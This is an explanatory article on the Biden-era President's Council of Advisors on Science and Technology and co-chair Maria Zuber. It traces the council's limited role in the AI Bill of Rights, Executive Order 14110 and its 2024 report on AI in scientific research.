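# Maria Zuber's PCAST and the Biden Administration's AI Policy

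## What the council was and what Zuber's role in it was

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a committee, made up mostly of experts from outside the government, that advises the president on science and technology. It writes reports and letters and has no power to make rules or direct an agency. Maria Zuber, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-chaired PCAST under President Biden from 2021 to January 2025. In those years, the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement on how automated systems should protect the public. Biden also signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the government opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared access to computing power and data.

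The council worked alongside the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which wrote the Blueprint, and the same person helped lead both for most of the period. About thirty people, including Zuber, gave the council's advice together, and officials made the decisions. The overlap makes it easy to credit the council with those decisions, or Zuber alone with the advice.

### The order that set up the council

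Every president since Harry Truman has kept some form of outside science council. *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024) traces that history through archives, official papers and 19 interviews with former members, and dates the present council to 1990, under George H. W. Bush. Biden re-established it a week after taking office with Executive Order 14007, the *Executive Order on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2021).

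Under the order, the president appoints the outside members, and the president's science advisor, a White House aide, is automatically a member. The order first limited the council to 26 members. The White House's *Executive Order on Amending Executive Order 14007* (2021) raised the limit to 32 that September, and nine days later Biden announced a council of 30. In practice, according to Evans and Matthews, the science advisor and the White House chief of staff find and narrow down the candidates together. Members serve only as long as the president wishes.

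The council had to meet regularly, answer requests from the president or the science advisor, and gather ideas from universities, companies, laboratories and other levels of government. Its subjects included the economy, public health, national security and racial equity. Biden's order did not list AI, though the phrase "other topics" could cover it.

PCAST also serves as the advisory committee required by the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, and reports to Congress every two years on the federal research program in networking and information technology. By fiscal 2022, AI was one of the program's 12 areas, as Blevins noted in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing.

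Biden gave further guidance in five questions to the incoming science advisor, Eric Lander. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* web page reproduced them. In one, Biden asked how the United States could lead in the technologies and industries of the future, especially in competition with China, but he did not name AI in any of the five.

Order 14007 gave the council two years. Biden extended it twice, the second time to September 30, 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14109* (2023). President Trump revoked Order 14007 in January 2025 with a new order (White House, 2025).

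### How advice reached the president

The president, the science advisor or a council member could propose a subject for study. The science advisor had the final say on whether the council would pursue it, after consulting the president, the chief of staff and other senior aides.

A working group then wrote the draft. According to Evans and Matthews, such a group usually has about ten members from outside government, and a PCAST member chairs it, often with one or two other specialists. The council's small staff and visiting policy fellows help with research and writing. Once the group has revised its draft, the full council's members authorize it and become its formal authors. The report or letter is addressed to the president, although many of its recommendations concern agencies, Congress or universities.

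Federal officials may not interfere with the council's findings, but PCAST can try out its recommendations on officials before issuing them. The National Academies, the country's independent scientific advisers, cannot do this. One member of President Obama's council told Evans and Matthews that the council was a "reflection of the executive branch."

This matters for judging the council's influence because, when a recommendation matches a later policy, the council may have shaped the policy, or officials may have told the council beforehand what they were ready to do. The interviews cover administrations only up to Trump's first, so they are better evidence of the council's general habits than of what Biden's council did in any one case.

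### What the public could see

PCAST is a federal advisory committee, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires it to do part of its work in public. It must normally announce meetings at least 15 days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It accepts and publishes written comments and releases agendas, minutes and final reports.

The rules allow shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, and notice under Biden could be very short. The Department of Energy (2021), which funds the council, announced an open online meeting four days before it began on September 28, 2021. The department's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2023) announced a closed meeting at the White House on September 14, 2023, and was published that same day.

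The science advisor, as head of OSTP, can close all or part of a meeting, usually on grounds of national security or privacy. All 46 meetings of Obama's council included a closed portion, where members could speak frankly with officials and sometimes with the president. Biden met his council once or twice a year.

Much of the remaining work was not public anyway. Working groups do not have to publish their papers, and the government can withhold drafts and members' messages from freedom-of-information requests because it treats them as "predecisional." When the council sought comments on generative AI in May 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, pressed it on public participation, citing the Act's requirement that committees make their working papers available. The practice that Evans and Matthews describe is narrower, covering the full council's papers but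 not those of its working groups. Outsiders can therefore read the council's recommendations and follow its open sessions, but they can seldom tell which member argued for a given sentence.

### The council beside OSTP

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the earlier White House science staff. OSTP was larger than the council, according to figures from Blevins.

| | OSTP | PCAST |
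|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order, which lapses unless the president renews it |
| Leadership | A director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms | The science advisor and one or two outside co-chairs |
| Staff | About 33 full-time posts in fiscal 2022, plus borrowed staff | Usually one or two full-time posts, plus unpaid members |
| Money, fiscal 2022 | $6.65 million from Congress | $366,000 from the Energy Department |
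| Authority | Coordinates research policy across agencies and helps review their research budgets | Advises, and may ask agencies for information |
| Main output | Policy frameworks, strategies and budget priorities | Reports and letters to the president |

The payroll figure understates OSTP's size because it leaves out employees lent by agencies and fellows paid for by outside bodies. A staff list from October 2022 has 136 names. Even so, OSTP could not command an agency. It set research priorities with the White House budget office and commented on agencies' spending plans, but the president, the budget director and the cabinet made the final decisions.

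OSTP could publish policy frameworks to guide the agencies, as it did with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and its technology team handled the day-to-day coordination of AI policy across the government. PCAST did neither, and it could not make agencies follow its advice.

The Energy Department has paid for the council since fiscal 2012, when Congress cut OSTP's budget by about a third after congressional leaders condemned the office's talks with Chinese officials. OSTP still managed the council and gave it administrative help. When the Department of Energy (2023) announced the renewal of the council's charter, the contact officer had an OSTP email address. The department's research catalog also lists OSTP as the research organization behind PCAST's *Report to the President on Supercharging Research* (2024), the council's report on AI in science. That listing reflects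 OSTP's administrative role and does not make the report a statement of OSTP policy.

A third body, the National AI Advisory Committee, deals only with AI. Congress created it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a coordinating unit within OSTP. The secretary of commerce appoints the committee's members. PCAST covers all of science and technology and depends on each president's order rather than a statute. The two bodies' advice is separate, even where both dealt with the same problem.

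### The seat that OSTP and the council shared

The science advisor's formal title is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The post needs no Senate confirmation, and its holder can advise the president in confidence. Biden's order made the science advisor a co-chair of PCAST, and Biden normally also made that person OSTP director.

Lander was the first to hold all three roles. He was a geneticist who had helped lead the Human Genome Project, and he was an outside co-chair of PCAST throughout the Obama years. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for January 20 and 21 list him as co-chair alongside Zuber and Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer. On February 8 the White House announced Lander's resignation, after an internal investigation found credible evidence that he had bullied staff.

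Biden then had Alondra Nelson, a deputy director of OSTP, lead the office, while Francis Collins, a former head of the National Institutes of Health, temporarily became science advisor and PCAST co-chair. For more than seven months before the Blueprint came out, the head of OSTP therefore did not co-chair the council. This makes it less likely that a shared leader carried PCAST's advice into the Blueprint than under the usual arrangement, in which the head of OSTP co-chairs PCAST. Arati Prabhakar took over all three roles after the Senate confirmed her as OSTP director on September 22, 2022.

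Prabhakar was still a co-chair at the end. PCAST's *Roster* from after October 2024 lists her with Arnold and Zuber, who had both served as co-chairs throughout.

### Members from technology companies

Four of the 30 members whom Biden announced in September 2021 held senior posts at companies with a large stake in AI. The White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) lists William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA; Lisa Su, chief executive of its rival AMD; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Phil Venables, chief information security officer of Google Cloud. All four were still on the late roster. Dally and Horvitz were among the members who knew AI best, Dally from designing the hardware that runs it and Horvitz from decades of researching it.

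Outside members could keep their company jobs because they served as special government employees, a category Congress created in 1962 to let the government use experts part-time. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes the government's ethics office as calling the conflict-of-interest requirements for such employees "important, but limited." Members received travel expenses but no pay.

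Federal law normally bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but advisory committee members can obtain a waiver. To grant one, the agency must certify that its need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict (LegalFix, *Requirements for issuing an individual waiver under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(3)*). Evans and Matthews report that every PCAST member receives a waiver.

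The argument for the waivers is that they let members discuss what they know best, which is a fair point for a subject like AI, where many of the experts work at companies. But a waiver leaves the financial interest in place. The main remaining check is the Act's requirement that membership be "fairly balanced", and the president has wide discretion over what counts as balance. Since drafting was private, outsiders could not easily check whether a company's interest had affected the text.

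OSTP faced a similar complaint. Blevins recounts press reports that money from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had indirectly paid two people's salaries there, and that Senator Charles Grassley asked the office in January 2023 for records on such arrangements.

### Zuber and Arnold as outside co-chairs

Zuber's background was in planetary science, a field far removed from AI. She earned a doctorate at Brown University with a thesis on how the surfaces of planets deform, worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and joined MIT's faculty in 1995. She took part in ten NASA missions and was the first woman to lead a NASA planetary mission, which mapped the Moon's gravity in more detail than ever before. She became MIT's vice president for research in 2013.

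Zuber also had experience in Washington. She had sat on a space exploration commission under George W. Bush and on the National Science Board, which sets policy for the National Science Foundation, from 2013 to 2020, chairing the board for two of those years. Arnold, her fellow outside co-chair, is a professor at the California Institute of Technology who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a way of evolving new proteins in the laboratory. She and Zuber were the first women to co-chair the council.

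PCAST's co-chairs schedule its meetings, set the agendas, assign members to working groups and run the public sessions. Under Biden's order they could also ask the heads of departments and agencies for scientific and technical information, which those officials had to supply as far as the law allowed.

Of the three co-chairs, only the science advisor had the final say on subjects for study and could close meetings or request security clearances for members. Evans and Matthews nonetheless treat outside co-chairs as an important source of independence. They found that the two councils with a science advisor as sole chair covered a comparatively limited range of topics. Zuber's position gave her influence over how the council spent its time, but it did not mean she wrote its reports, and it gave her no authority over OSTP.

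Zuber's statements on taking the post were about science in general. When Biden introduced her on January 16, 2021, she spoke of restoring trust in science, cutting carbon emissions, creating jobs and keeping the country competitive, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Maria Zuber ScM'83, PhD'86, P'11 selected for top science position*. She also hoped to use science to help struggling communities, and the council's White House page later printed this remark under both her name and Prabhakar's. In the September 2021 announcement of the full membership, Zuber said that science and technology "permeate so many elements of government decision making" and promised an equitable and inclusive approach. Neither that statement nor the January remarks quoted in the newspaper mention AI.

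## From the AI Bill of Rights to the executive order, 2022 to 2023

On October 4, 2022, OSTP published a 73-page statement of the protections people should have when automated systems affect their lives. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is built on five principles, listed here under the names that Winters (2022), in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, gives them:

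- Safe and effective systems: a system should work, and it should not endanger the people it affects.
- Freedom from algorithmic discrimination: it should not put people at a disadvantage because of traits such as race or sex.
- Data privacy: its operators should not collect data without good reason or watch people without limits.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when a system is in use and understand how it reaches decisions about them.
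- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where that is appropriate, and to reach a human being when the system fails.

Most of the document explains how to put these principles into practice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who advised OSTP for 15 months and helped write the document, told Hendrix (2022), in the interview *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that the team wanted to go beyond high-level principles. So for each principle, he said, the team set out the reasons for concern, what people should expect, and examples of organizations already putting it into practice.

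Alondra Nelson, then OSTP's deputy director for science and society, was the Blueprint's main public voice. Brookings (2022), the Washington research institute, described Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist also at OSTP, as leading the office's policy on AI and society, including the Blueprint.

The Blueprint was not legally binding on agencies or companies, and it placed no limit on lawful police or intelligence work. *About this Document*, a page of legal notices from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, calls it a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy." Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher who joined the same interview, still thought it mattered. He said the Trump administration had funded AI and issued two executive orders on it without ever addressing civil liberties broadly. But he faulted the Blueprint for doing too little to reveal which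 algorithms the government was using.

### Whether PCAST shaped the Blueprint

*PCAST*, a web page by a contributor to the council's 2023 call for comments, states that the council's work "directly affected" both the Blueprint and Executive Order 14110. The only PCAST work on AI that the page describes is the AI working group's, which began in May 2023, seven months after OSTP published the Blueprint.

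Any earlier influence would have had to come by another route, most likely through Eric Lander, who led OSTP and co-chaired PCAST when the project became public. Venkatasubramanian traced the plan to an op-ed that Nelson and Lander wrote on October 8, 2021. But Biden had named the council's 30 members only 16 days before. Venkatasubramanian had been at OSTP since May and recalled that a whole team there had worked on the idea for some time, so the new council seems unlikely to have been the source of the plan. Lander resigned four months after the op-ed, and the two bodies shared no leader for most of the remaining drafting.

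Neither OSTP's account of its sources nor Venkatasubramanian's suggests that PCAST as a body helped write the AI Bill of Rights. OSTP's *Listening to the American People* describes six panel discussions with outside groups, two listening sessions that drew about 300 people, and 130 written responses to a request for information on biometric technology, such as face recognition. Google and Microsoft, which each employed a PCAST member, both sent responses, so they did not need the council to make their views known. When Venkatasubramanian listed the people who had informed the text, he named companies, advocates, a group of high school students and agencies "literally across the board", but not PCAST. A council member may still have commented privately on a draft.

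### The spring of 2023

Two events changed the discussion of AI policy over the following months. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The political scientist Sarah Kreps later told the council that a hundred million people tried it in two months. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, issued its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the risks in context), measure and manage. The framework gives organizations a method for finding and reducing the risks of a system, while the Blueprint describes what the public should be able to expect from it.

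Prabhakar promoted the framework on March 30, when she announced an online resource center to help people use it. She also said the administration wanted a National AI Research Resource, because "deep-pocketed companies" were driving the most advanced work. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) covers both her speech and the council's April 4 meeting with Biden.

Only the opening of the April meeting was public. In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden (2023) said the group would discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and he cited the Blueprint, which his administration had already proposed. He said companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and he asked Congress for a privacy law. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." Zuber was there and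 Biden thanked her by name, but the public transcript contains only his remarks and the reporters' questions.

On May 13 the council announced a nine-member working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request. The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led it. The other members were Jon Levin, Saul Perlmutter, William Press and the council's four members from technology companies: William Dally, Eric Horvitz, Lisa Su and Phil Venables. Zuber was not in the group.

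In its invitation for public comments, PCAST mentioned drug design, medicine and computer programming as well as bias, privacy and intellectual property. Its five questions were much narrower:

- How can people get trustworthy information and confirm where a piece of media came from?
- What can be done about malicious actors who use AI to manipulate beliefs?
- Which technologies and policies could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
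- How can citizens' messages to elected representatives avoid being drowned out by AI-generated noise?
- How can people learn to recognize AI-generated misinformation and impersonation?

The group said it meant to build on the Blueprint and the NIST framework. It also directed readers to three formal requests for comment that agencies had already opened, on national AI priorities, the electronic monitoring of workers and the accountability of AI systems. Other parts of the government were therefore already working on much of AI policy when the group began.

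### The hearing on May 19

Six days later the council heard from six experts, in San Diego and by video. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), summarize each talk. Prabhakar was away at the G7 meeting in Japan, so the two outside co-chairs each moderated a session, Frances Arnold on AI in science and Zuber on AI's effects on society.

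The speakers on science were mostly optimistic. Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and NVIDIA, had trained a language model on the genomes of viruses and bacteria, including coronavirus variants from the first year of the pandemic. The model predicted variants that appeared later, including delta and omicron. She also described a weather model that ran about 45,000 times faster than conventional ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. Finding a single structure by experiment can take years. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University was more guarded. She warned that AI could amplify human bias and that industry increasingly dominated research and the hiring of talent. She was campaigning for a national effort to widen access to AI research.

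Zuber's session was about AI's risks and how to address them. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that ChatGPT cited nonexistent articles and had invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. He wanted research on how to evaluate such models and tell when they are failing. Daron Acemoglu of MIT feared that AI would repeat the pattern he saw in earlier office software and robots, which took over workers' tasks without creating enough new ones. He thought AI could instead add to people's skills, but that the industry was not heading that way and would need "a significant regulatory shock" to change course.

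Kreps, of Cornell University, addressed the working group's questions most directly. In her experiments, most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing. She and her colleagues had also sent members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators letters on guns, health and schools written by an earlier language model. Few of the legislators replied. Her larger worry was that people might stop believing anything they read.

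The minutes record that Zuber moderated the discussion with these three speakers, but they omit the questions and answers. She had moderated a session on nutrition the day before, so her moderating this one is only weak evidence that she had a special interest in AI. In closed session, the members reviewed the meeting they had held with Biden in April and identified the main lessons of the public talks, but the minutes do not list those lessons.

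### What the public asked the council to do

The written comments, due by August 1, show how hard it would have been to agree on advice about disinformation. Commenters disagreed most sharply over whether to impose legal requirements. Public Citizen (2023) wanted a law requiring labels on all AI-generated content, a ban on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in elections, and licenses for large language models. It thought a pause in developing generative AI would be justified but was unlikely to happen. The group conceded that some people would evade a labeling law, but it expected most to obey and thought a clear rule would help establish a norm.

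The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, was warier of mandates in its *Comments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group* (2023). Photographers can already attach a tamper-resistant record of an image's origin and edits. The group argued that requiring such records by law would suppress lawful pictures by people who could not afford the tools or would be in danger if someone traced their work. It preferred that developers of AI for high-risk uses disclose how they built it and submit to independent tests based on the Blueprint and the NIST framework. It also wanted agencies to get better at exposing fakes, and noted that only one in four official election websites used the secure ".gov" address.

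Other contributors doubted that technology could solve the problem. Public Knowledge (2023), which campaigns on internet policy, said that malicious actors would ignore voluntary labels and that the Constitution protects most disinformation as speech. Its first recommendation was tax credits for local news. Tian, Curl and Huang (2023), in *Invitation for Public Input on Generative AI*, defended detection software as one safeguard among several but warned that it wrongly flagged the writing of non-native English speakers more often. Edward Tian had a stake in the question because he had developed the detector GPTZero.

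On July 21, eleven days before the deadline for comments, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, such as watermarks, which are hidden signals in the content.

### Biden promises an order

Biden met the council again on September 27, at a San Francisco hotel, to discuss AI and health care. According to *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023* (Collins, 2023), Prabhakar spoke first, followed by Zuber and then Biden. Tao and Greene were among the 12 other members present. Neither Collins's reports nor the transcript of the president's remarks includes what Zuber said.

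Biden (2023), in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, thanked Zuber and later remarked that, "as we just heard," AI could transform research. Prabhakar or Zuber had evidently just made that point, though the transcript does not show which. Biden then promised, "This fall, I'm going to take executive action." He said this in his opening remarks, before the private discussion, so he had already decided to act. The council's members could at most have influenced what the action contained.

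### What Executive Order 14110 did

Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). The order's text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), groups the administration's aims under eight principles: safety, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

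The order's strongest provision directed the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models." These are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of tests in which people looked for dangerous behavior. Until the secretary set a permanent threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

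Most of the other provisions gave tasks to officials. NIST had 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework. OSTP had 180 days to set up a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and agencies would then require this screening as a condition of their life-science funding. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to start the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Biden also cited the Blueprint and the NIST framework as steps to build on in protecting civil rights, but this did not make the Blueprint's principles binding.

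It is uncertain how much of this came from PCAST. The council discussed AI with the president in April and again less than five weeks before he signed the order. Prabhakar, as both co-chair and head of OSTP, could also have passed on members' views at any time. But Biden was hearing from many people. In a speech on June 20, he listed the council alongside the heads of AI companies, a panel of outside experts and a planned meeting with civil rights and consumer groups. The council's AI report appeared six months after the order, so it could not have shaped it. The public remarks and minutes from the council's 2023 meetings contain no PCAST proposal that the order later adopted, though the council may have had influence in private.

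### From society to science

The order gave PCAST one task, in section 5.2(h), under "Promoting Innovation." The council had 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to send the president and make public a report on AI's potential role in "research aimed at tackling major societal and global challenges." The report had to discuss what might hinder the effective use of AI in research and what practices would keep that use responsible.

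The working group had covered research from the start, as the May hearing shows, but the subject of all five questions to the public was gone. The order assigned that subject, and others raised in Zuber's session, to officials with staff and legal powers.

| Subject | Who received it | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in research | PCAST | Public report to the president | 180 days |
| Tracing, labeling and detecting AI-generated content | Secretary of commerce | Report on tools and standards, followed by guidance | 240 days for the report |
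| Powerful models that anyone can download | Secretary of commerce | Public consultation and report | 270 days |
| Jobs and wages | Council of Economic Advisers | Report on labor-market effects | 180 days |
| Workers displaced by AI | Secretary of labor | Report on how agencies could support them | 180 days |
| Discrimination by automated systems | Attorney general | Meeting of federal civil rights offices | 90 days |

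Assigning the work on AI-generated content to the Commerce Department made practical sense because NIST is part of it. In a letter to OSTP about the problem that September, Senators Hickenlooper and Thune (2023) noted that NIST had recently set up its own public working group on generative AI. By December NIST (2023) was asking for public comments on its tasks under the order, including the one on AI-generated content. Those tasks overlapped with the council's questions about verifying sources and detecting fakes. However, the section on AI-generated content covered tools and standards, and did not address the council's question about keeping citizens' messages to their representatives from being drowned out.

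It is not clear who narrowed the council's subject. White House staff may have kept the contested questions for agencies that could act on them. Or the members may have preferred a topic closer to their expertise, since most of the working group were scientists or technologists. In that case, Prabhakar may have had their choice written into the order. Biden's remark in San Francisco shows only that the council's leaders were talking to him about AI in research a month before he formally asked for the report.

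## The April 2024 report on AI in research

The White House released PCAST's response to Biden's request on April 29, 2024, two days after the deadline. *Supercharging Research* (2024) argued that AI would speed up nearly every science if researchers had access to the models and data, checked the results and stayed in charge of the work.

Terence Tao and Laura Greene still led the AI working group, which prepared the report. John Banovetz of the manufacturer 3M had joined, so five of the ten members now worked for companies.

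The group consulted 18 people from outside the council. At least five worked at the White House, including Ben Buchanan, its special advisor for AI. Officials therefore had a chance to influence the advice, although they did not review the drafts. Another of the 18, Andy Parsons, ran Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which works on proving where images and video come from. The group probably consulted him because of its original questions about disinformation.

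### The case for using AI in science

PCAST began with the obstacles that slow research. Experiments and clinical trials are expensive and slow. Scientists may face more possible compounds or theories than they can examine, simulations can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and data are often incomplete. AI can pick out promising candidates to test, approximate a simulation in a fraction of the computing time, and find patterns in messy data. The council covered seven areas: materials, computer chips, weather and climate, fundamental physics, social science, basic biology, and the uses of biology in farming and medicine.

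AI also makes mistakes, and the council acknowledged that language models can state falsehoods convincingly. But it said science already has ways to catch errors, including laboratory experiments, clinical trials, conventional simulations and formal verification, in which software checks each step of a mathematical argument. If most of the compounds an AI model suggests are useless, laboratory tests will show this, and the search may still cost less than trial and error.

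This argument is strongest where a test is quick and decisive. It is weaker for some of the council's other examples, such as forecasts of local climate fifty years ahead, because nobody can check them before they are needed. The council also argued that other countries would develop AI for science anyway, so the greater risk for the United States was failing to lead, but it offered no estimate of the harms to support that comparison.

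### Access to models and data

The most powerful AI models belonged to a few companies, and most researchers could not examine or adapt them. PCAST pointed out that scientists cannot properly repeat a study if they cannot use the model behind it. It also feared an "AI monoculture," in which many fields depend on the same few models and miss the same answers. The high cost of using advanced models and the salaries at technology companies were drawing researchers away from universities and government.

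As a remedy, the council recommended expanding the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), then three months old, to its planned full size. It also wanted the resource to help researchers develop smaller models that need less computing power. For comparison, it cited Britain's plan to spend £300 million on a similar service. The council did not specify in the written recommendation who should pay, but Greene told the council that the group wanted Congress to fund the NAIRR in full.

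Researchers also need good data. AI programs learned to predict protein shapes by training on public databases that already held hundreds of thousands of known structures. The council thought some of the government's records could be just as valuable, such as military satellite images for predicting wildfires and health records for improving patient safety.

Many of these records contain personal or secret information, so the council recommended giving approved researchers access under secure conditions and releasing anonymized versions. It suggested expanding two programs, the National Secure Data Service Demonstration and the Census Bureau's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. It also recommended techniques such as differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise so the results reveal little about any one person. The council conceded that no technique could protect privacy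 completely.

The agencies that hold the records would do most of this work. PCAST also wanted research funders to enforce their rules on sharing data from the studies they pay for, and to encourage scientists to share AI models trained on those data.

### Companies, grant rules and AI assistants

American companies were investing tens of billions of dollars in AI research, while the National Science Foundation had recently announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes. PCAST wanted funding agencies to support more projects that brought together universities, companies and government laboratories, for example to build public scientific data sets. Agencies might have to change how they dealt with industry and which researchers they could fund.

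The council warned that a company's commercial aims might conflict with a project's public purpose, and said that partners should agree on intellectual property and licensing at the start. It gave no other advice on managing such conflicts, although some members' employers were likely to become partners. Apart from endorsing the existing plan for the NAIRR, the recommendation sets no budget or deadline, so it is hard to say what would count as carrying it out.

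Scientists build on one another's findings, so a biased or unrepeatable AI result can mislead people well beyond the team that produced it. Unlabeled artificial data can also contaminate the records that later studies use. To encourage responsible use, the council recommended that funding agencies consider requiring a plan from any researcher who uses AI. In it, the researcher would assess risks such as bias, leaks of private information and harmful applications, and explain how people would supervise each automated step. Agencies could provide model procedures to limit the paperwork. The council also recommended that the National Science Foundation and NIST continue to support research on measuring qualities such as accuracy and fairness.

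In the slides for the council's April 23 meeting, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (misdated 2023), the working group wrote that agencies "should require" the plans. In the published report, the council asks them only to "consider" doing so, so an agency could follow the advice by discussing the idea and rejecting it. The council may have softened the text after the meeting, or the working group may simply have shortened it for the slides.

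The last recommendation was about how to divide work between scientists and AI. PCAST thought their strengths were complementary because AI could search enormous data sets without tiring, while people could reason from a few examples and plan strategically. It expected scientists working with AI to do better in the near and medium term than either scientists alone or fully automated research.

Funding agencies were to adapt their grants to let researchers try new ways of working with AI assistants, but not require them to. Universities and journals would also have to give more credit for work that traditional measures of productivity overlook, such as building a good data set.

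### Weather forecasting as an example

Conventional weather models divide the Earth into a grid and calculate, step by step, how conditions change at each point. The National Weather Service runs its global model four times a day, forecasting up to 16 days ahead at a resolution of about 13 kilometers. An Energy Department climate model can reach a resolution of three kilometers, but a supercomputer takes weeks to simulate one possible version of the next ten years, and one version is not enough to estimate how likely a severe flood is in a particular town.

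PCAST expected AI to add local detail to coarse simulations, a process known as downscaling. A model learns from past records how broad weather patterns develop over particular terrain, then sharpens a simulation to a resolution of one kilometer or less. Because this is thousands of times faster than running a conventional simulation, researchers could produce hundreds or thousands of possible futures and count how often a dangerous storm occurs. The council imagined a government website where people could enter a ZIP code and see the risks to their area over the coming decades.

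AI can also make the forecast itself. FourCastNet, a model that NVIDIA helped develop, produces a week-long global forecast in seconds, about as accurately as conventional models do. But its resolution is only 31 kilometers, and it depends on a conventional model for its starting conditions.

The council admitted that AI models were sometimes inaccurate, and it wanted forecasters to keep using the slower simulations to initialize and check the AI models. It then predicted that being caught off guard by extreme weather would become "a thing of the past." That prediction goes well beyond these limits, and even an excellent forecast does not ensure that people receive a warning or can leave.

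### What the council took from the White House and what it left out

PCAST offered the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as models for researchers' plans. Both were voluntary, but an agency that adopted the recommendation could have required grant recipients to follow them. Some of the Blueprint's principles, such as testing a system before using it, suit research well. Others, such as letting people opt out, have little relevance to a search for new alloys, and the council did not explain how scientists should adapt them.

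The council left national security, jobs, the authenticity of images and video, education and criminal justice to the other bodies that Biden's order had assigned to study them. Within science, it named risks including false results, bias, loss of privacy, heavy use of energy and water, and large numbers of poor AI-written papers. It also warned that tools for designing proteins could help someone create a toxin or make a disease more dangerous, and called for screening and monitoring to prevent this.

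The council wanted people to supervise AI to prevent errors and misuse. It did not discuss whether an AI system might pursue aims its developers did not intend, or escape human control. It associated fully autonomous AI with science fiction and with the long-term goals of some of the technology's supporters.

### The meeting of April 23, 2024

The council discussed the report at a one-hour online meeting. According to PCAST's minutes, Tao described the uses of AI, Greene presented the recommendations, and Frances Arnold moderated the discussion.

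Zuber asked whether the working group had discussed what makes a data set high-quality and trusted, including requirements for archiving and peer review. Tao replied that there were standards for keeping data open and replicable and for tracking where they came from, and that the NAIRR could set standards for open data sets. He and Greene both mentioned FAIR, a standard for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Greene added that AI might help by checking original data for signs of error. The minutes record no answer about peer review, and data that are easy to find and reuse can still be wrong.

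Arnold asked how open resources could also be secure. Greene said this still needed to be worked out. William Dally of NVIDIA said developers could sign a model cryptographically, so users would know if anyone had altered it. Tao described ways to protect private information in training data. Neither method would stop someone from using an unaltered open model to do harm.

Greene herself expressed the sharpest doubts about the report's examples. Tao had told the council that scientists had used AI to predict millions of new, stable materials that a laboratory could make automatically. The written report more cautiously describes nearly half a million of the predicted materials as likely to be stable enough for possible growth in a laboratory. When Arnold asked how researchers would verify such predictions, Greene said that people had to be involved at every step and that nobody in her field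 believed Google DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials.

Greene studies correlated electron materials, in which electrons strongly affect one another. These include many superconductors, which carry electricity with almost no loss and were among the main hopes described in the report. Greene was passing on her colleagues' opinion and gave no data, so her remark is not enough to establish whether the predictions were useful. Tao agreed that laboratory experiments would be the "final arbiter."

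Dally warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI research by investing too little. He urged immediate funding for the NAIRR and noted that India had just announced a $1.2 billion investment in AI infrastructure. NVIDIA sells the processors that run much of AI, so it could expect to gain from this spending, but the two university scientists who led the working group made the same recommendation.

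Other members worried about how people would use the tools. The physicist Saul Perlmutter said that AI could leave people "armed but dangerous," able to produce analysis that looked real but answered the wrong question. Dennis Assanis, president of the University of Delaware, said that every field would need guidance on giving credit and verifying results.

The council voted unanimously to accept the report. Zuber and Arati Prabhakar thanked the working group, and Zuber closed the meeting.

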